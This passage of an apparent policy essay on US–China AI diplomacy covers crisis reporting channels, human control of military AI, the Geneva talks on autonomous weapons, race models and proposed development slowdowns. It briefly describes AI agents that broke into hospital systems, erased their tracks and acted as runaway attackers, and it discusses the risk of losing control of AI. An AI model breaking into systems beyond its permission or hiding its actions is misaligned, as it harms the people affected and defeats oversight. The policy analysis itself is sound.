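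It could do this without revealing how the developer trained the model. Deciding whether to reveal the flaw the agent had exploited would be harder. The hospitals in Chengdu would need to know about the flaw to fix it, but if nobody else had discovered it, China could use it against American hospitals that run the same software. The United States might first ask the software's maker to fix the flaw for everyone, which would protect its own hospitals but leave those in Chengdu exposed for longer.

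### Reporting or staying silent

If the United States reports the attack, China learns who caused it and how to repair the damage. China also learns something about what an American agent can do and how long the developer took to notice the attack. The United States learns from China's reply how far the agent got, but it loses some secrecy, admits fault, and may face demands for compensation.

Silence protects those secrets only if China cannot discover them on its own. Silence may also lead China to blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so either could misread a technical failure in this way.

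A simple calculation shows when a government should report. Suppose retaliation for a supposed attack would cost the United States 100, and China has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the accident if it hears nothing. Silence then has an expected cost of 10. A report costs 3 in secrets and embarrassment, and lowers the chance of a misreading only as far as China believes it. (The numbers are invented.)

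| Chance of a misreading after a report | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 10 |
| 6% | 9 | 10 |
| 8% | 11 | 10 |

Reporting is better for the United States only if it lowers the chance of a misreading by more than 3 percentage points. In the last row, China hardly believes the report, so the United States does better to stay silent. A fast line is therefore little use unless the receiver has some reason to trust the message. Technical records that China can compare with its own would help, as would earlier contact between the people on each end. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

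A government is also more tempted to stay silent when the other side is unlikely to trace the accident, because silence can then be expected to spare it blame. Detectors in Sweden picked up radiation from Chernobyl, but an AI agent that copies files and erases its tracks may leave no evidence that another country can find. The channel would probably carry more reports of obvious accidents than of hidden ones, although a hidden break-in may do more harm the longer it continues.

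Concern about relative gains can prevent a report that would otherwise be worthwhile. In the first row of the table, the United States saves 4 by reporting. Suppose China gains 8 from the same report, because its hospitals recover sooner and it learns something useful about the agent. In Grieco's formula, the report is worth 4 − 4k to the United States, where k is its sensitivity to the gap in gains, so it stays silent if k is above 1.

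The two countries might gain about equally over many incidents if they reported about equally often. The 2026 accidents suggest that the United States could do more of the reporting, at least at first. But American officials may expect the reverse. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, as Frudd reports. If each government expects the other to cause most of the incidents, both have a reason to set up the channel, but one of them will be disappointed once it is in use.

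### The case for a thin channel

The channel could help even if it never carries more than a few messages. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results. In his view, China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on AI. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

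A thin channel also requires little of either government. Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The governments could begin with accidents that companies have already disclosed. Discussing these would give away almost nothing and would let each side learn what the other considers serious. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this kind of conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". The result would be modest, but officials could discover misunderstandings before they have to deal with an emergency.

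The line might not work when relations are bad. Talks between the American and Chinese militaries on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. China has also refused to answer emergency calls. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful during tensions if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

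The channel's link to trade talks may make it more fragile. Bessent and He are also the main negotiators on tariffs, and United Daily News reports that their teams are preparing the AI dialogue through the same talks. This gives the officials regular contact and lets them trade concessions across subjects, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt talks about accidents. In September the governments extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, so such a dispute may test the channel early in 2027.

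Military contacts have grown in the meantime. Defence officials spent two days in Washington in early November discussing crisis communications, according to The Korea Times. But a planned memorandum on preventing military accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

A government could also use reports as intelligence. A rival that receives several detailed reports could work out which safeguards fail, how quickly developers notice, and perhaps which software flaws their models can find. A country that asks about an attack also reveals how much of it the country has traced. This is a milder form of the transparency-security trade-off, since the sender chooses what to include. But a report that leaves out too much would be useless to an affected hospital, which needs to know what happened.

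Blame may be a harder problem. Bessent's claim about Chinese models was wrong as a general statement, since OpenAI's agents had carried out the best-known attack of the year. A Chinese official who heard it would have reason to expect Washington to use any Chinese report as further proof of the claim. American officials could fear the same treatment from Beijing. The US and Soviet navies reduced this problem by discussing incidents at sea away from the press, and AI officials could also agree to keep reports confidential. That would be difficult after an attack on a hospital, because patients would want to know who was responsible.

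A dishonest government could even use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as the work of a runaway agent. The receiving government would have to judge the claim from technical evidence and from whether the attack stopped. In his Caixin article, Abiri points out that even honest reports only help after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

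## Human control of military AI and the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments can try to prevent accidents with military AI by promising to keep people in control of it. The United States and China have made two such promises, one in 2024 about nuclear weapons and one in 2026 about major military actions. Since 2014, governments have also held talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They have not agreed on a binding rule.

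### The promises made in Lima and Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was new for China. The United States, Britain and France had said the same about their own arsenals in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to do so too.

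The Lima statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the information a leader bases it on. If an AI system misread radar data and reported an attack, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision. American policy in 2022 also kept people involved in the steps that inform the decision.

Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen covers more than nuclear weapons but is much vaguer. The evidence for it comes from Bessent's CNBC interview of 20 November 2026. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a single drone strike, while the second would cover only the start of a campaign.

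China's foreign ministry gave a more general account. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the ministry wrote that both countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the military commitment.

The two accounts are compatible, since keeping all AI under human control includes keeping military AI under it. But China's version commits China to very little. Xi may have said more in private than his ministry wrote down, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment. Without a joint text, Bessent's statements are better evidence of what the US believes was agreed than of what China accepted.

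### What "human involvement" could mean

A person can be involved in a military decision at several levels.

| What a person approves | What the machine can still decide |
|---|---|
| An operation: its aim, area and starting time | Which targets to attack, and when |
| A target list: particular targets, or types of target, in advance | When to attack, and whether a target still matches the list |
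| A single strike: this attack on this target, now | Which targets to suggest |

The American government has not explained whether it means that a person must approve each strike or only the launch of a major operation, as Centrum.cz points out. If only the launch needs approval, a general could approve an offensive and then let drones choose every target for a week.

Approving a target list gives more control, but the list can go out of date. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time and then return to ordinary service. A commander could lawfully list the bus while it carried troops, and the weapon could find it a day later, when it was full of civilians.

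Armed forces also have practical reasons not to require human approval for every strike. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 50 seconds after the ship detects it 15 kilometres away. If ten arrive together, one officer has five seconds to judge each. For more than forty years, navies have therefore used guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

Even approval of every strike may achieve little if people have no time to check. Suppose that software proposes 300 targets a day and that 5 per cent of them, or 15, are mistakes. (The numbers are invented.)

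| How people are involved | Mistakes they catch | Mistaken attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| A commander approves the whole operation | None | 15 |
| One officer spends two minutes on each target | 10% | 13.5 |
| Five officers share the targets and spend ten minutes on each | 80% | 3 |

Each officer in the table works ten hours a day. If there is only one officer, that person still approves every strike, but the result is only slightly better than with no checks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also said China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to keep such checks short.

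Diplomats in Geneva have argued about the same point. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the chair of the talks asked whether the laws of war always require direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether indirect control is acceptable in some situations, with people making the important choices before the weapon starts searching.

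### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add a protocol for each type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties. Khaama Press explains that they decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

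Because of this rule, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are willing to take part. The rule also lets each of them stop the others from starting talks on a protocol that the blocking state would never have to join.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, according to the mandate quoted in United Nations (2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a voluntary code. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The most detailed account of its contents comes from a Japanese news site, in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the agreed elements, states should:

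- operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the length of an operation and the area it covers;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon;
- guard against biased data and against people trusting a machine too much;
- accept that responsibility for an attack can't pass to a machine.

The group also agreed on a description of the weapons, which it had failed to do for years. Under this description, a lethal autonomous weapon system can identify, select and attack a target without its operator intervening. The description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time.

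Under this exclusion, a weapon may fall outside the Geneva description if software suggests a target and an officer approves the strike after two minutes, because a person chose the target and the time. This arrangement also satisfies every version of what Bessent said in Shenzhen. Software that recommends targets could therefore influence thousands of attacks without being covered by either set of commitments.

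The experts reached consensus partly by deleting provisions that some of them disliked. The August draft banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final report omits the ban and these requirements, as well as a rule that states should review a weapon's legality again after modifying it.

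Diplomats discussed the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an unofficial transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

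States also disagree about what the remaining text means. The report calls for "control and human judgment", but Türkiye said for the record that this sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States praised the same passages as a critical advance. Governments could accept the phrase more easily because it doesn't specify when or how often a person has to exercise control.

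### The October vote and the November mandate

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for milder resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office.

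The vote did not bind the Geneva talks, where the parties met from 16 November to decide what the experts should do next. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the result.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
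| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | A text whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference ended early on 21 November. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties had agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. In 2028 the experts will recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so the states that refused to negotiate in 2026 will be able to block it.

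The decision still goes further than the previous mandate, because the experts must now write the instrument itself, not only its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty remained open, according to A News. The Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. The parties agreed on little else and could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for their conference.

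### The case for a treaty and the case against

Support for a binding treaty grew quickly in 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. By the middle of the November conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is well below the 163 votes in October, probably because the resolution called for "an instrument", which need not be binding. The General Assembly also has more members than the CCW.

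The treaty's supporters say that more discussion will not settle the remaining disputes. Austria argued that without common rules, each state would interpret the law in its own way. Ireland and New Zealand wanted a negotiation to settle the points the experts had failed to agree on. Norway and Switzerland did not insist on a single binding text and were willing to combine legal rules with voluntary guidelines. France said it could accept a negotiation but would work with others on a mandate that everyone could support.

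The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that behave unpredictably. A sensor might identify a soldier but fail to detect that he is wounded or surrendering, and the law forbids attacking soldiers who are. The Red Cross also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military by nature and very unlikely to become civilian before the weapon strikes.

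The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. At the September meeting, it had asked for more detailed work on how existing law applies and for states to share information voluntarily about their practices.

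Russia takes a similar view but was blunter, telling the same meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing argument for additional bans or restrictions. It accepted that humans must control these weapons but said each state should decide how. Israel said little in September beyond defending the CCW as the right forum and stressing that the report did not settle what kind of instrument should follow.

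China's position is harder to determine. In September it said it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and wanted a mandate that all sides could accept. In 2018 it had offered to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. In 2022 it described unacceptable weapons as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that can change their own behaviour beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict almost nothing. Abstaining in October lets China avoid blame for blocking a treaty without committing to join one.

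Several states worry more about who would join a treaty than about its contents. Singapore said that a treaty without the states most capable of making these weapons would hardly be effective. South Korea wanted all the major states in the process. India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising a technology with legitimate uses.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States offered an alternative to a treaty in February 2023, when it published a Political Declaration on the military use of AI at a summit in The Hague. Breaking Defense (2023) describes it as a list of non-binding practices and principles based on Pentagon policy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also included a provision that states keep humans in control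 of nuclear decisions, but the version other governments endorsed that November left it out.

The summit was the first in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced its own text, separate from the Political Declaration and also non-binding.

| Text | United States | China | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed | About 60 |
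| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse it | 58 by late 2024 |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | About 60 |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | 35 |

Of the 85 countries that attended the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 signed its 20 principles, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The principles were somewhat more specific than earlier texts. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to share information about their oversight of military AI where national security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

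That may explain some of the hesitation in A Coruña, but it doesn't explain the American decision well. The United States had signed comparable texts in 2023 and 2024, when it already regarded China and Russia as rivals. The change of government in Washington is the more obvious cause, as it was when the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement on AI in 2025. American policy on a binding treaty hardly changed, though. In 2023, under Biden, the State Department told Breaking Defense that it was not the right time to negotiate one.

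### Why the military powers reject binding rules

One explanation is that they fear losing an advantage. According to Breaking Defense, American officials worried that a treaty would hold back the countries that complied while others carried on. Recent experience with mines gives this worry some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because Russia never joined it and could use mines against them.

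But if relative gains were the whole problem, the United States and Russia should not both oppose the treaty so readily, because a limit that weakened one more than the other would appeal to the one it weakened less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under a treaty the United States lost useful weapons worth 2 and Russia lost useful weapons worth 6. In Grieco's formula, the treaty would be worth −2 − k(−6 + 2), or −2 + 4k, to the United States. A government with a k above 0.5 would want the treaty despite losing weapons, because Russia would lose more. If each country lost 2, the treaty would be worth −2 to both at any k.

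Each government might still believe it would lose more than the other, since neither knows exactly what the other is building. A simpler reading is that both expect an absolute loss. They may value autonomous weapons mainly for wars against other opponents, many of them weaker, in which case the treaty's effect on the balance between Washington and Moscow hardly matters. This concern is also about military advantage, but it differs from the one Grieco described, which is that a partner will gain more from cooperation.

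A separate explanation is that software is hard to verify. Two drones may differ only in whether the program waits for a person to approve each strike, and an operator can change that with an update after the inspectors leave. Records of every attack might show who approved what, but they would also reveal how an army chooses its targets, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security acute.

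However, states have accepted other CCW rules without inspectors. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has 111 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, even though it has no inspection system. Violations of that protocol would probably be discovered because they would leave people blind. An autonomous strike may leave the same crater as one an officer approved, so a ban on autonomy would be harder to enforce even after a war had begun.

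The problem of verification therefore probably makes a treaty less attractive, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for refusing one. Neither Russia in September nor the United States in its November paper, as described by 日本時事新聞, relied on it. It also doesn't easily explain why states fought over deletions from a non-binding text. If verification were the obstacle, a government could naturally have asked for research on ways to check software before deciding on a treaty.

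Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons most often argue that existing law is enough. Armed forces must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Commanders have these duties whatever weapon they use. These governments argue that a treaty would either repeat the law or forbid weapons that an army could use lawfully.

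This argument would be more convincing if the governments making it had been willing to write down what existing law requires. The ICRC considers that the ban deleted in September only applied the old rule against indiscriminate attacks to new weapons, and Brazil also said the ban derived from existing law. Restating the rule should not have burdened a state that already obeyed it. The transcript does not show which delegations insisted on the deletion, so it does not support attributing the deletion to the United States or Russia.

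Those delegations may have had an honest objection. Requirements for a weapon to be "explainable" or "predictable" are more technical than those in older treaties, and modern AI systems are hard to explain. A strict reading could rule out most weapons that use machine learning, even if they hit the wrong target less often than soldiers do. But this is a disagreement about what the law means, which is the usual reason for writing a more specific rule.

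The evidence best fits the explanation that governments want to decide for themselves how much human control is enough. Russia said so openly. Under both Biden and Trump, the United States has preferred a text it can revise as technology and its own practice change. Such governments would probably refuse a binding rule even if they were sure every rival would obey it. Fear of a rival's gain may strengthen the refusal, particularly in wartime, but is not needed to explain it.

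These states also oppose letting others negotiate, which is odd because a CCW protocol would bind only its members. One possible reason is the stigma that India worries about. A treaty with a hundred members could make autonomous weapons harder to sell and allies reluctant to fight alongside an army that uses them. The supporters could try to create that pressure through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots had identified the Assembly as a possible forum before the conference, according to A News. Russia and South Africa both oppose moving the talks, although South Africa wants a negotiation and Russia does not.

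### Whether the bilateral pledges were simply cheap

The promises in Lima and Shenzhen required neither country to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or publish anything about its armed forces. The Lima promise succeeded largely because neither country had to give up anything it wanted. No American or Chinese leader is known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, and handing over the decision would reduce the leader's own power.

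A promise can be useful even if it requires no sacrifice. A president who feared that the other side had automated its nuclear response might feel pressure to automate his own. If each side prefers human control as long as the other keeps it, the situation is a stag hunt, and neither gains by cheating. The Lima statement could therefore last without inspectors, although it would be more reassuring if it also covered the warning systems that inform a leader's decision.

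The same reasoning is weaker for conventional war, because an army that stops asking for human approval may be able to strike first. Two armies that had promised to have a person approve every strike would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise nobody could check would offer little protection. The Shenzhen understanding, read narrowly, avoids this problem because commanders can comply without slowing any strikes.

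A rule requiring human approval would slow an army more if it covered individual strikes than if it covered only major operations. Approving a major operation would add almost no delay, since heads of government normally approve wars anyway. Approving a target list might take hours, and the list would need regular updating. Approving every strike would slow the whole army and would be impossible for some missile defences, which the rule would have to exempt.

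However, states may not agree even when a commitment requires little of them. The principles in A Coruña were also non-binding, and neither the United States nor China signed them. China took more than two years to match the American, British and French commitments on nuclear weapons. Both bilateral promises came when the two presidents were meeting and probably wanted something to announce. Both also had the advantage that no other state could hold out for different wording.

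The promise had little to do with the wider contest. Mint reports that a few days before Bessent announced it, Washington had tightened controls on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' remote access to them. The United States could restrict China's supply of computing power and agree with it about human control in the week of the Shenzhen summit because the agreement left both armed forces free to use as much AI as they could build. A limit on which strikes a machine may carry out would have been a much harder test of their willingness to cooperate, and neither government has published anything about Shenzhen that includes such a limit.

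## Proposals to slow or cap frontier AI development

Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, a limit on frontier AI would restrict what each country could build. It might be a pause in training new models, a cap on a model's abilities or computing power, or a mandatory wait before developers use a new model to help build the next one.

Slowing or capping frontier development is the hardest kind of AI cooperation because it restricts the very advantage states are seeking. The United States can warn China about a runaway agent or share a safety test without losing its lead. If it stops training better models, it gives up what its leaders say they are competing for. Each government has to weigh the risk of losing the race against the risk of losing control of what it builds, and nobody has measured either risk.

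### What the models of an AI race assume

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

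Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake by setting its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is how much less it values a safe win by the leader than its own. The follower does better by overtaking if s is above Δ/e, so the leader has to lower its safety level to Δ/e to stay ahead.

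| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

In this model, a larger lead and less hostility make the race safer, but more information can make it more dangerous. In one case with two bitter rivals, the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent if neither knows its own skill or the other's, and 67 per cent if each knows both. This is a problem for arms control, because inspectors who showed two states that they were nearly level could make the race more reckless if the agreement later collapsed.

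The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which extra safety always slows a team down. The teams cannot make a deal, so the model describes the race that an agreement would have to stop, but it can't be used to predict whether the agreement would hold.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a technology over time. Each state can deploy the technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster would harm both states and that even bitter enemies would prefer defeat to disaster.

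In one model, a hostile state that is slightly behind can be the most dangerous, because it may be able to win only by cutting corners on safety. A state far behind has little to gain from trying. If the hostile state draws level, the shared risk falls, because it can compete without taking that risk. A larger lead is therefore not always safer. China might be in the dangerous position, but the model includes no estimate of how many months behind that is. Safety research can also backfire, because a state may then deploy technology it previously thought too risky.

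Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, leave disaster out of a state's calculation altogether. They define its security as

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is the weight it gives to the rival. This resembles Grieco's formula on Snidal's scale, applied to capability instead of the gains from a treaty. Catalini and colleagues assume that safety work slows progress, and that states treat defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a distant one. A state that pauses alone falls behind, so both race with as little safety as they can manage.

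They call this a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula alone doesn't always produce one. Suppose ψ is 0.8 and both states start with a capability of 10. Each can add 5 by racing or 2 by being careful. If both race, each gets 15 − (0.8 × 15), or 3. If both are careful, each gets 12 − (0.8 × 12), or 2.4. Both would therefore rather race than keep a pact, even one they fully trusted. They do better by both being careful only if ψ is above 1 or if they take into account the harm from a disaster. The formula shows how a government might behave if it ignored the shared danger, but that danger is the main reason to propose a pact.

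### When a pact is better than racing

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the United States, losing it is worth −50, and it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Losing control of AI would be worth −1,000. A pact with China is worth 40 and cuts the risk of losing control to a fifth. (All these numbers are invented.)

If there were no risk, racing would be worth (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 50), or 55, which is more than the pact. If racing carries a risk p of losing control, the two choices are worth:

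- Racing: 55(1 − p) − 1,000p = 55 − 1,055p
- The pact: 40(1 − p/5) − 1,000(p/5) = 40 − 208p

The pact is better for the United States if 847p is more than 15, where p is its estimate of the risk of disaster. This holds for any risk above about 1.8 per cent, so the United States can prefer the pact even if it thinks disaster is unlikely.

The table shows how this threshold moves with the American lead and with how bad leaders think a loss of control would be.

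| US chance of winning | Threshold if loss of control costs 200 | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 5.1% | 0.6% |

A larger lead makes the United States less willing to sign a mutual limit, although in Armstrong and colleagues' model it makes the leader more careful. Both can be true because a lead lets a state slow down on its own but gives it more to lose from a pact that treats both sides equally. American officials who want to widen the lead before negotiating may therefore find a mutual limit less attractive once they have done so. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the size of the lead.

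China's chance of winning in this example is 30 per cent, so racing is worth −5 to it even without any risk. If the pact is also worth 40 to China, it should always prefer the pact, and the leading country is the obstacle to a deal. But Chinese officials may also think they have a 70 per cent chance, especially if they believe they are only two or three months behind. Both governments would then race at any risk below 1.8 per cent, even though they can't both have a 70 per cent chance of winning.

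Many researchers put the risk well above that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes, based partly on surveys of researchers, that racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, racing is worth about −103 in the example and the pact about 9.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might still race, accepting a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Even officials who want to avoid catastrophe may race if they doubt that a pact to slow development would hold. If China raced in secret and won, the United States would be behind and still face the full risk of a disaster.

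| Risk from racing | Racing | Pact that China keeps | Pact that China breaks | Chance of cheating the US can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 36 | −69 | 2% |
| 5% | 2 | 30 | −98 | 22% |
| 10% | −51 | 19 | −145 | 42% |

With the risk at 10 per cent, the United States would still race if it thought the chance of China cheating was above 42 per cent. With the risk at 2 per cent, it would sign an agreement only if it were almost certain that China would comply. Verification therefore matters most to governments that think the danger is small, which are also the least likely to pay for it.

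The risk, p, also determines which game the two states are playing. A state that cheats while its partner keeps the pact is certain to win. Winning is worth 100 − 1,100p, which is more than the pact offers until p reaches 6.7 per cent. Between 1.8 and 6.7 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 6.7 per cent, they are in a stag hunt, in which neither wants to cheat if it expects the other to keep the pact.

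Roussel and colleagues find similar shifts in a more detailed model. Depending on the size of the lead and how bad the states think losing control would be, both race, both pause, each pauses only if it trusts the other, or the leader pauses while the follower races. A forced race is most likely when the two are nearly level. Smaller rewards for winning and moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a pause easier.

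One paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Much of its evidence concerns researchers and the public, such as polling in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. Less of it concerns the leaders who would have to sign an agreement. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

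### The calls to slow down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. According to Forbes' *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, Amodei wanted democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that they comply. He warned that China could gain geopolitical dominance if the United States accepted limits and China did not keep to them.

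On 30 November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, and that the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

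OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with safeguards before it crosses each new threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that they want common industry standards, so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and said this had hurt its competitive position.

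In the blog post *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) points out that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes. In a treaty, a shared speed limit would probably keep the leader ahead, whereas a ceiling on capability would favour the follower unless the two governments raised it before China reached it.

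The proposed delays are short compared with an American lead of six to nine months. Even if a 60-day wait delayed each generation of models by the full 60 days and China did not slow down at all, the United States could go through about three generations before losing a six-month lead. With a 14-day wait, it could go through about 13. Each wait should set developers back by less than its full length, because they can keep using older models for research in the meantime.

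Companies, like states, fear that rivals will overtake them if they slow down. Congress can impose a waiting period on every American developer, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China.

American leaders, including Trump, have mostly responded to these calls by citing competition with China. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Bessent said that laboratories should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Johnson's objection applies most strongly to a moratorium that China does not join, so it is weaker evidence that he would reject a limit shown to bind both countries.

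### China's objections

Chinese officials and state media treated the September calls for an AI slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes China Daily comparing them to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering".

Yet on 14 September, the day the editorial appeared, a Chinese standards body published a framework in which it said AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement. The body called for vigilance in case humans lost control of the technology. China therefore isn't dismissing the danger when it objects to a slowdown.

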